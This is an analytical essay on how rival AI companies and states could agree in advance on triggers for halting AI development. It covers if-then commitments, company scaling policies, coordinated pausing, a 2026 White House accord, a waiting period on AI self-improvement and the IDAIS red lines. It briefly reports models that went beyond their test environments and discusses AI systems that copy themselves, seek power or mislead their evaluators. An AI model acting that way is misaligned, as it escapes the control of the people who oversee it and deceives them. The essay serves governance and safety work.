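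That last condition matters for a halt trigger because a rival that has fallen behind will want to call the agreement a mistake. If later discoveries could void the agreement, that rival could usually find one to cite. Limiting the inquiry to what the signatories could have known makes this excuse harder to use, but it also keeps them bound by criteria that later research has genuinely discredited.

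An expiry date is a simpler safeguard. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought warns, though, that whoever is stronger at the review will get better terms, and that the parties may race to be stronger by then. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that stronger parties have often broken deals they made when they were weaker. Forethought is unsure whether states could enforce a deal with such high stakes, but is more hopeful than not.

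### Fixing criteria before meeting the candidates

These models assume that people deliberately pursue their interests. Psychologists have found that people can also adjust their criteria to favour the result they want, while judging the facts evenly. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) describe three studies in which participants assessed men and women for jobs associated with one sex. *Empirically based search practices*, a set of slides from the University of California, gives the design for one of these jobs, police chief. The applicant was either streetwise or well educated, and either a man or a woman. Both men and women evaluated each of these four versions. They judged how strong the applicant was on each kind of credential, how much each kind mattered for success in the job, and whether the applicant should be hired.

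The evaluators rated men's and women's credentials as equally strong, but they changed how much importance they gave those credentials, deciding that the job called for whatever a candidate of the preferred sex had. When evaluators had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

This is the most direct experimental support for premise 2, because it finds the bias in the choice of criteria. A company might report a competitor's test results accurately and still be biased in the same way, by deciding that the capability in which the competitor leads is the one that justifies a halt. Accurate testing would not correct this bias, but committing to the criteria beforehand might.

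The comparison has limits. The experimenters could conceal the applicant's sex, but no one can keep AI companies from knowing where each of them is strong. The evaluators also set their criteria alone, without negotiating with a competitor and without billions at stake. Three studies are also a small body of evidence. *Creative destruction in science*, which discusses renewed tests of several older findings, including gender discrimination in hiring, cautions that many published results are hard to replicate.

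Research on bargaining suggests that stakes make the problem worse. Vermeule cites work by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein on self-serving bias, which skews negotiators' judgments of fairness towards their own interests. If the leader of an AI race and its closest rival propose different thresholds, each may sincerely believe that its own is the neutral one. Honesty would not remove this disagreement, but negotiating before the parties know their positions in the race might prevent some of it.

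### Visible leaders and suspect drafters

Critics can object that AI companies already know their relative positions. A competitor that agreed with Karpf about Anthropic's lead had little reason to think it didn't know who would gain from a halt.

A company will sign unless it is fairly sure that it will be behind when the trigger fires, which may be years later. Even if one company is visibly ahead in 2026, there can be considerable doubt about who will lead in 2028. That doubt supports the claim that rivals might agree on triggers. It gives less support to the claim that they would draft them impartially, which requires each company's odds of being ahead to be closer to even.

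Politics offers better moments for agreement because each election renews the uncertainty about who will gain. When the US Senate debated a law on counting electoral votes in 1886, Senator John Sherman pointed out that it had come up at the start of an administration, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision". Competition between AI companies has no regular equivalent of an election. A leader that uses its models to build better ones might extend its lead without having to win it again, and in that case it would only become clearer who will gain. For premise 2, this is a reason to agree soon, even if the best moment has passed.

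Another objection is that an advance agreement only moves suspicion from the call for a halt to the drafting of the triggers. Instead of asking in 2028 why a company is calling for a halt, a rival can ask in 2026 why that company wants a threshold for one capability and not another. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 gives some support to this objection. Vermeule cites a study by Robert McGuire which found that delegates' votes correlated with the economic interests of the people they represented and, less strongly, with their own.

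Moving the suspicion to the drafting stage has advantages. Rivals then have time to propose different wording, demand something in return or refuse to sign, whereas in an emergency they can only comply or resist. A company that has accepted the wording is also in a weak position to complain later that it was rigged, unless someone hid something from it. These points won't persuade a company that took no part.

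Drafters can reduce the suspicion further by borrowing from conflict-of-interest rules. Vermeule distinguishes these rules, which ensure that decision-makers won't gain, from veils, which leave them uncertain whether they will. In 1791 the French assembly writing a new constitution voted to bar its own members from election to the first legislature, so they would not be tempted to give it too much power. When the US Senate tries a president after impeachment, the Chief Justice presides in place of the vice president, who would become president after a conviction.

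By the same reasoning, rivals could leave the choice of thresholds to scientists who hold no shares in any AI company and agree not to work for one for some years. This works even when everyone can see who is ahead. The drawback is that, as Vermeule notes, specialists often understand an industry because they have worked in it and still have friends there, while outsiders without such ties know less. Some of the people who best understand the most advanced AI models work for the companies that build them.

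### Fair rules and precise rules

The hardest problem for premise 2 is that the best time to agree on a fair trigger, before anyone knows whom it will favour, is also when drafters know least about the danger. They don't know which capabilities will matter or how to test for them. They can write a broad rule, which somebody will have to interpret later, when the gains are visible, or an exact rule, which may name the wrong capabilities or tests.

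Vermeule describes this problem in general terms as a trade-off between neutrality and information. If every law took effect ten years after its passage, legislators would be much less able to favour themselves, but the country would live under laws written by people who knew nothing of the past decade. He thinks the result might be disastrous.

The probability model used earlier for warnings can measure the loss. There, a positive result from a good test raised the probability of danger from 10 to 67 percent. Suppose that drafters working too early choose a criterion that detects only 60 percent of real dangers and fires in 30 percent of harmless cases. A positive result then gives

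0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27) ≈ 18 percent.

Nobody could accuse the drafters of bias, but their criterion would be no better evidence for a halt than an unsupported call from a company that would gain from one.

Vermeule separates a rule's timing from its clarity. Congress can write perfectly clear rules about who succeeds a dead president either before or after the death, so an early rule can be precise. The reason to write the rules before is that members will not yet know which candidate each one favours. The example works because everyone understands in advance what a president's death is, and legislators in 1886 could describe it as well as legislators can today.

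Some dangers from AI are easier to describe in advance than others. Drafters can already describe in some detail what it would mean for an AI system to help build a biological weapon, because they know what such a weapon is and which steps in making one are difficult. A general loss of control over AI systems is much harder to describe. Rivals could write exact triggers for the dangers they understand and leave the rest for later, but they would then have no agreed trigger for what may be the greatest danger.

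Companies could also agree early on how to revise the thresholds and set the numbers later. An agreement might say who may change a threshold, what evidence they need and how long the change must wait before it takes effect. The delay would serve the same purpose as the election that must take place before a change in congressional pay takes effect. Companies voting on a new threshold would have recent knowledge of the danger but be less certain which of them would reach the threshold first.

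This works best when the companies' order changes faster than the danger grows. In the earlier example, a year's delay persuaded a likely loser to sign because there was a 30 percent chance that the order would reverse in that time. Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents covered only the next six to twelve months. If a threshold had been revised in response, and the revision delayed for a year to keep it fair, it could have taken effect too late.

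## Triggers that AI companies have written

Researchers, companies and the White House have all drafted rules for what AI developers should do about dangerous models, and some of these rules include a halt. Whether such a rule could protect the party invoking it from the charge of pretext depends on whether rivals wrote it together, whether they did so before anyone knew who would gain, and whether it binds all of them. A company that writes a rule only for itself can show good faith by following it, but when it calls on a rival to stop, it cannot point to a standard the rival has accepted.

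### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. His main example is an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly increase the number of people able to make them.

The commitment begins with a capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In this example, the tripwire is the model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

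Developers then need a test for the capability. Ideally, they would ask determined people without relevant expertise to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the results, but nobody could do this safely. A more practical version would set laboratory tasks as hard as the most difficult steps in making the weapon, using a harmless substitute. Researchers could also have a human expert play a future model and advise novices by text message, then turn the novices' questions into quick automated tests. In 2024 developers mostly used much easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that failed these was probably far from the tripwire, but passing them didn't establish that a model could guide an amateur through the whole process.

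The example requires two safeguards. The company must deploy the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting weapons advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. To check the first safeguard, the company can ask a "red team" to try to get the advice, and approve the safeguard only if the team fails.

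If the safeguards are not ready, the company must not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing development once tests showed that a model was getting close to the tripwire. The commitment can therefore halt development before the dangerous capability exists, which leaves a margin for error. Tests can underestimate a model because the testers prompted it poorly, or overestimate it because it memorised similar tasks during training.

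Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about AI could still accept such a commitment. Those who think the capability is coming soon would expect the commitment to lead to real safeguards, while those who think it is decades away would expect it to require little more than testing. This makes agreement easier, but it relies on a different kind of uncertainty from premise 2. Two companies may both doubt that a trigger will ever fire and still know which of them a halt would favour.

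In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed five criteria for choosing which capabilities deserve a tripwire. The capability should be one that is linked to a plausible threat and might appear relatively soon. The safeguards against it should be hard enough to need advance preparation. Without those safeguards, there should be a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The description of the capability should be clear enough to guide the design of tests.

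He suggested six capabilities that might qualify:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction;
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective;
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws;
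- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it.

For each tripwire, Karnofsky wanted a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For the first capability, the test might require a model to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be less dangerous in the real world than in the test, but no practical test could show this. He therefore argued that its developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act. This would help with premise 3, because rivals who adopted the rule would have decided beforehand how to treat a doubtful result.

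### What companies had promised by 2024

Karnofsky made his example clearer than a company's policy would be, because companies also have commercial and legal aims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published relatively detailed policies of this kind when he wrote. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes what each policy required at the time.

| Policy | Condition | What the company would stop |
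|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model scores above "medium" in a risk category after safeguards | Deployment at "high", and further development as well at "critical" |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A model reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready | Deployment and development, as far as needed |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A model reaches a test threshold before suitable safeguards are ready | Deployment or development, unless the company adds other protections |

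OpenAI scored models in four risk categories, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its decisions depended on the score after safeguards, so it could deploy a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought the score down to "medium". If a model still scored "critical" with safeguards, OpenAI's rule was to stop developing it.

Anthropic modelled its policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The company promised stricter protection at each higher level of capability. A model that substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, for example by helping people make biological weapons, would require the third level, called ASL-3. Anthropic would then have to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the model, and make theft expensive even for a state. The company would also need strong measures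 against misuse, including a maximum time for responding to "jailbreaks", or tricks that get a model to break its rules. Anthropic committed to pausing deployment and development whenever necessary to keep those promises.

Google DeepMind left itself more freedom. It did not specify which safeguards would apply at each capability level, although it planned to do so later. If a model reached a threshold too early, the company could pause work or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. Because it could choose another precaution instead of a halt, its promise to halt was much weaker.

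The timing of these policies was fairly good for premise 2. Karnofsky believed that even the best models of 2024 could not yet pose the catastrophic risks in question, so nobody could be sure whose model would reach a threshold first. But each company wrote its own criteria, knowing its own strengths and plans, and bound only itself.

Such a policy can still make a company's warning about its own model credible. If OpenAI had announced that one of its models had scored "critical" and that it was stopping development while its rivals carried on, it would have been warning against its own interest. If it had then asked Google DeepMind to stop too, the policy would have been little help, because Google DeepMind had different thresholds and had never agreed to stop over a score that OpenAI gave its own model.

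A company that writes a rule alone can change it without anyone else's agreement, perhaps after learning what it would lose by following the rule. Karnofsky noted that most of the companies' proposals were explicitly early, exploratory or preliminary, and that none came with an explanation of how the company had chosen its tripwires. He defended the haste on the grounds that companies that waited for thorough research might have waited years while their models became more dangerous. This is a good reason to publish a provisional policy, but a rival cannot safely assume that a provisional threshold will stay in place.

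Sixteen companies had also announced that they would establish similar frameworks in time for an international AI summit in France in 2025. They had agreed to have the same general kind of rules, which is much easier than agreeing on a threshold. Two companies could both keep this promise and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Coordinated pausing

A scheme from 2023 would have connected one company's test result to its rivals' work. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that all developers of the most capable models should pause certain activities whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. The authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

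1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
4. During the pause, the developer analyses the dangerous capability and puts safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume the paused work only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

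A model "fails" by showing a dangerous capability. Its developer then has to stop training and deploying that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and stop publishing related research that could help others build them. A company cannot withdraw a model once it has released it for anyone to download, so participants would also have to keep their most capable models on their own servers.

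The developer could tell its rivals directly or announce the result publicly. Alternatively, the companies could hire the same auditor and give it the right, in each contract, to inform all of them. During the pause, the developer would isolate the model, protect it from theft, study why it failed and try to make it safer. Alaga and Schuett cite earlier advice that companies should plan for such interruptions by finding other uses for their computing power and not promising release dates.

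The scheme comes in four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, the companies agree on the conditions for a pause. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several companies, which have all agreed to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires companies to run the tests and to pause.

The agreement among companies and the shared auditor come closest to passing all three tests. Rivals could write the conditions together and sign before any model had failed, and each signatory would be bound. The shared auditor also removes the need for a competitor to invoke the trigger. The legal version could bind companies that refused to sign, but if legislators chose the thresholds without them, those companies could still complain that a competitor had influenced the choice.

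Coordinated pausing makes a company's report about its own model less credible. A company that stops alone after a bad test result helps its rivals, so it has little reason to invent one. If the result also stops its rivals, a company in the lead might gain from failing its own test. An outside evaluator therefore matters more in a joint scheme than in a company's own policy.

Joint triggers also multiply honest mistakes. Suppose that six companies each have one harmless model and use the test from the earlier probability model, which gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A company that responds only to its own result has a 5 percent chance of stopping unnecessarily. If one positive result stops all six, and the errors are independent, the chance is

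1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent.

Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also wanted to avoid missing dangerous models, and they left open how to balance the two. They listed architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria for when models are "similar", but they did not define the term, which would decide which rivals had to stop. A company whose model fell just outside the definition could continue while its competitors waited, so rivals would have as much reason to argue about whether their models were similar as about whether they were dangerous.

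In a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent thought that laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should pause development if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". But the statement does not specify what counts as sufficient, so people who agree with it can still disagree about every actual case.

By default, nothing enforces the scheme except the developers' goodwill. The paper suggests adding whistleblower programmes, outside investigators and legally binding contracts, under which a company could be sued for breaking its promise. It identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle to coordination and suggests that involving a third party might avoid some of the difficulty. Sacks's complaint about a cartel shows that an agreement to pause can arouse suspicion even before any legal review.

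### The White House Accord

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Donald Trump and executives of the rival companies Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a two-page safety agreement on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the accord covers only machines far more capable than people.

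The accord asks companies that train and deploy the most capable models to set up four layers of control. First, companies should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should watch for risks including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not enter computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

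None of these layers includes a condition for stopping. If an auditor discovered that a model had broken into another company's computers, the developer would have to fix the problem, but it could keep training the model in the meantime. The other five signatories would not have to do anything. A committee of the developer's own board has the final say. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino reported that the agreement created no new regulatory requirements, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also described the commitments as voluntary.

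The accord does better than the earlier company policies on two of the three tests, since six competitors accepted the same wording and made the same commitments. It covers several of Anthropic's closest rivals but no Chinese companies. Its timing matters less because it does not provide for a halt, so it gives nobody the advantage that a halt would bring. For the same reason, a signatory could not cite it when asking a competitor to stop.

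Recent incidents may help explain why the companies found it easier to agree on controls than on a requirement to halt. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, half of the accord's signatories, had all disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments. If the accord had required a halt after any such incident, these companies would have had a good idea of how the clause might affect them.

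The signatories could still add triggers later. They agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which gives rivals a place to negotiate a threshold. They had no such place when each was writing its own policy. They also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the agreement "a start" and something the whole industry could come to, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

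### A speed limit on self-improvement

Two months later, Amodei outlined possible legislation in his second essay on pacing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised its five parts. Companies at or near the front of the field would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, submit it to mandatory testing, and admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The fourth part would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. The fifth would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security, and so resembles an if-then commitment with the force of law.

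The proposed speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, which Amodei regarded as a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and for other routine work. At the extreme, a model might build its successor, which might then build another, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thought that AI could not yet do this but might soon, and that no company should allow it.

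He proposed a waiting period to draw a line between these extremes. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his comparison of the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

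As a halt, this stops one use of one model for a limited time. Unlike Karnofsky's tripwires, it does not require anyone to find that the model is dangerous. The wait begins whenever a company makes a large enough advance, so no competitor has to call for it and risk being accused of pretext. This is an advantage over a trigger that depends on a disputed judgment of risk, but it shrinks if the agency uses its power to extend the wait, because companies could then lobby for longer delays when a rival was ahead.

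Critics can also question who gains from the wording. Deciding whether a model is "significantly" more capable requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the race. Suppose a leader finishes a model 90 days before a follower finishes an equally good one, and the waiting period is 60 days. If the rule compares each model with the best in the industry, only the leader has to wait, and its head start in using the model for research falls from 90 days to 30. If the rule compares each model with the same company's previous one, both companies wait and the head start remains 90 days, so a leader would prefer this version.

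*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates of how much a waiting period would slow AI progress, made by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. With a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027, the median delay was about two months for AI that could fully automate AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. The estimates are highly uncertain, and they generously assume that companies wait after every small improvement.

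Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. In September Amodei hoped pacing might provide an extra year or two for safety work, but 126 days is about a third of a year. The two forecasts support each other less than they seem to, because both depend on the same model of how AI will develop.

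Rivals would accept such a mild rule more easily than a full halt only if it reduces the commercial stakes by more than it reduces the protection. In the earlier example of two rivals, cutting every gain and loss to a tenth leaves the break-even point unchanged, at a 75 percent chance of being behind.

The speed limit does well on only one of the three tests. If it became law, it would bind every American company near the front of the field, including those that opposed it. But it came from the head of a company that critics already saw as the leader. Competitors could try to change the terms before legislators voted, though they would negotiate knowing roughly how they ranked.

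Lifland supported a waiting period but wanted a longer one. He thought limits on the computing power used for AI research were more promising than Amodei's capability thresholds. He also supported Amodei's proposal to let the government block training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland replied that disputed judgments seemed unavoidable given the state of the science of risk assessment.

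### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic adopted a delay without waiting for the law, but it is much shorter than the one Amodei recommended. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise that, for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. Parekh adds that the company can still use the model for safety and security work, and that Amodei described the company's measures as experiments, with no permanent commitment.

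The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the shorter period to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum, which suggests that a company acting alone will restrain itself less than it wants the law to restrain everyone. Critics can also easily point out that Anthropic has asked its competitors to accept a wait several times longer than the one it now accepts. Amodei answers that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting immediately on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

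Anthropic made two larger sacrifices. It postponed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its classifiers, programs that detect attempts at misuse. The Straits Times reported that the delay had let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

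The pause in releases works much like an if-then commitment, because the company is withholding models until a safeguard is good enough. The training delay had no such trigger. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. In both cases the company itself decides when to resume. A rival has little reason to object while Anthropic restricts only itself, but would have good reason to if Anthropic asked everyone to stop until Anthropic was satisfied.

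These measures are better evidence of good faith than of protection. According to Parekh, Amodei pointed out that six weeks matters in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But because other research continues during the training delay, Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. For the same reason, Anthropic may be giving up less than six weeks of progress.

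The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect if the company keeps to it throughout rapid self-improvement. Lifland estimated that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, while Gould and Bostock estimated a 37-day delay to superintelligence. Häggström, who had wanted companies to stop rather than slow down, wrote that the offer nearly left him speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his own view, that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of Anthropic's models, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

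### Whether rivals copy a good rule

Amodei has long argued that one company's example can change an industry, which he calls a race to the top. He wrote that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. By his account, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. If he is right, a rule that one company writes for itself could become a common standard without negotiation.

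By 2024 three leading companies had published policies with a similar structure, and Amodei noted that the White House Accord advocated steps similar to the outside evaluation that Anthropic had already promised. This is some evidence that safety practices can spread, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's example caused the others to act.

Mowshowitz doubts that the strategy is worthwhile. Anthropic's example has more influence when the company is ahead, but staying ahead encourages others to race too. He also considers the standard at the top of this race woefully inadequate, and points out that a company can set a good example from second place. He worries, too, that recruits may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

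Halt triggers are harder to spread by imitation than most safety practices. Admitting outside evaluators may win a company recruits and customers immediately, whereas copying a rival's halt threshold exposes it to a possible loss later. A company can also adjust the threshold to suit its own models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did when each wrote its own policy. Imitation then produces similar rules but no agreement that one company should halt because of another's result.

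Amodei made his broadest promise in the passage where he rejected stopping AI development. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This has the form of an if-then commitment, but the condition is a belief held by Anthropic, so no evaluator could test whether it had been met. No competitor has agreed to stop if the condition is met.

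## Red lines proposed between states

An AI company can bind only itself and any competitor that agrees to sign, whereas a government can bind every company in its territory. A United Nations panel estimates that the United States holds about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). An agreement between these two states could therefore cover most of the companies that might otherwise refuse a trigger. Scientists and campaigners have asked states for such agreements, usually in the form of red lines.

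Crossing a red line may itself be the harm that a halt should prevent, as when an AI system copies itself without permission. To stop work in time, the parties therefore need an earlier warning sign and an agreement on who must stop what when it appears.

### The Beijing list

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries drew up a list of red lines at a two-day meeting in Beijing, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the meeting. It was published by the research organisation FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. The participants included three Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and governance specialists such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. On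 the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to FAR.AI.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, which its drafters did not regard as a complete list:

1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.
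2. No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. No AI system should make people substantially better able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
5. No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other four lines.

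The fifth line protects the evidence for the rest, because a model that can deceive its testers could pass every other test.

Such a list can do little without further terms, as the swarm attack that alarmed Amodei shows. One government might have said the agents had demonstrated the ability the fourth line forbids, and another that the economic losses were too small to prove it. Even if both had agreed that the agents crossed the line, the list would not have required anyone to stop anything.

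The scientists knew that the list needed more work, and wanted researchers to turn the red lines into tests before there was a serious risk of crossing them. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross them. The scientists also wanted governments to register large training runs, and to make access to global markets depend on whether a country's rules met a common standard. Restricting market access would penalise a country for lacking rules, but it does not specify when a developer should stop work on a particular model.

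Scientists from both leading countries wrote the list of red lines together, at a time when nobody could be sure whose models would approach a line first, so neither Washington nor Beijing could easily dismiss it as the other's invention. But the scientists could not commit their governments to the list, so neither state can accuse the other of breaking a promise.

### Turning a red line into a trigger

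IDAIS supplied several of the missing parts at its next meeting, in Venice in September 2024. The resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduces "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts had approved the safety case.

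Combining these ideas with the first Beijing line gives a trigger with five parts. In the illustration below, the red line and the condition for ending the halt follow IDAIS, while the test, its numbers and the other parties' duties are hypothetical.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Red line | No AI system should be able to copy itself unless people approve and help |
| Early warning | In a sealed test network, a model copies a dummy set of weights to a second machine and starts it running, without help, in at least 2 of 20 attempts |
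| Evaluator | An auditor accepted by all parties tests every new model above an agreed size |
| Consequence | The developer stops training and deploying the model, and the other parties do the same with any model that reaches the same score |
| End of the halt | Independent experts approve the developer's safety case |

The drafters would have to decide how early the warning should come. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months. If a model must complete tasks four times as long as those in the warning test to copy itself across the internet, later models would get there after two more doublings, which gives the parties about 8 to 14 months to prepare. If the tasks are only twice as long, the parties have four to seven months. These figures assume that the trend continues and that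 copying is much like other software work.

A longer margin leaves more time for safeguards, but it also stops models that are further from the danger. A developer told to stop at the early warning can truthfully object that its model cannot yet copy itself across the internet. If the rivals had agreed only on the red line, that objection would be strong, and they would have reason to suspect anyone who called for a halt before the line was crossed. The original agreement therefore has to include the warning threshold.

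IDAIS also cautioned that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, so it wanted a safety case as well. A model that fails to copy itself in 20 attempts might succeed with better instructions or more time. The halt in this illustration would protect people only from models the test catches.

The dialogues have since turned to more immediate dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the fifth meeting focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Participants warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. The priorities the university lists are protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on advanced models and improving evaluation. Better evaluation would help with triggers, but the other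 two are defences that states can adopt without halting anything.

### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, a much larger group urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to ensure that the lines were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

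People from rival companies could sign together partly because the Call does not commit them to any particular red line. The organisers give examples but leave the choice and the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They also leave enforcement open, though they suggest combining a treaty, national regulators and an international body to verify compliance. An employee's signature is therefore weak evidence of which halt their employer would accept.

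Some of the examples concern uses of AI, such as letting a system decide to launch nuclear weapons. A state can respect that line by keeping people in command, whatever models its companies train. Others concern capabilities, such as a system's ability to replicate itself without authorisation. A state may have to halt a company's training to respect those lines.

One of the examples, the "termination principle" in the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, comes close to being a trigger. The organisers cite it as an obligation to shut down any AI system if people can no longer ensure meaningful control over it. It has both a condition and a consequence, but it lacks an early warning and a test for whether control is still meaningful. A government might also find it hard to shut down a system that it no longer controlled.

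The Call asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but its organisers' own plan was more modest. They hoped that by then either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or ministers would issue a joint statement opening negotiations on a treaty.

They report some progress towards a shared list. In six months they held six workshops in five countries, and the same six areas of risk came up at each:

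- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Agreeing on topics is a useful start, but a trigger needs a threshold within a topic. Rival states can agree that cyberattacks are dangerous and still disagree about which models are too good at carrying them out.

Governments had still not met the demand in early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline. The organisers had hoped that the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would define clear and verifiable red lines. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a later discussion thought the Geneva talks had stayed abstract. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who both signed the Call, also lead the scientific panel that advises the Dialogue.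 They made no policy recommendations there because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, after the deadline.

### Negotiating when to brake

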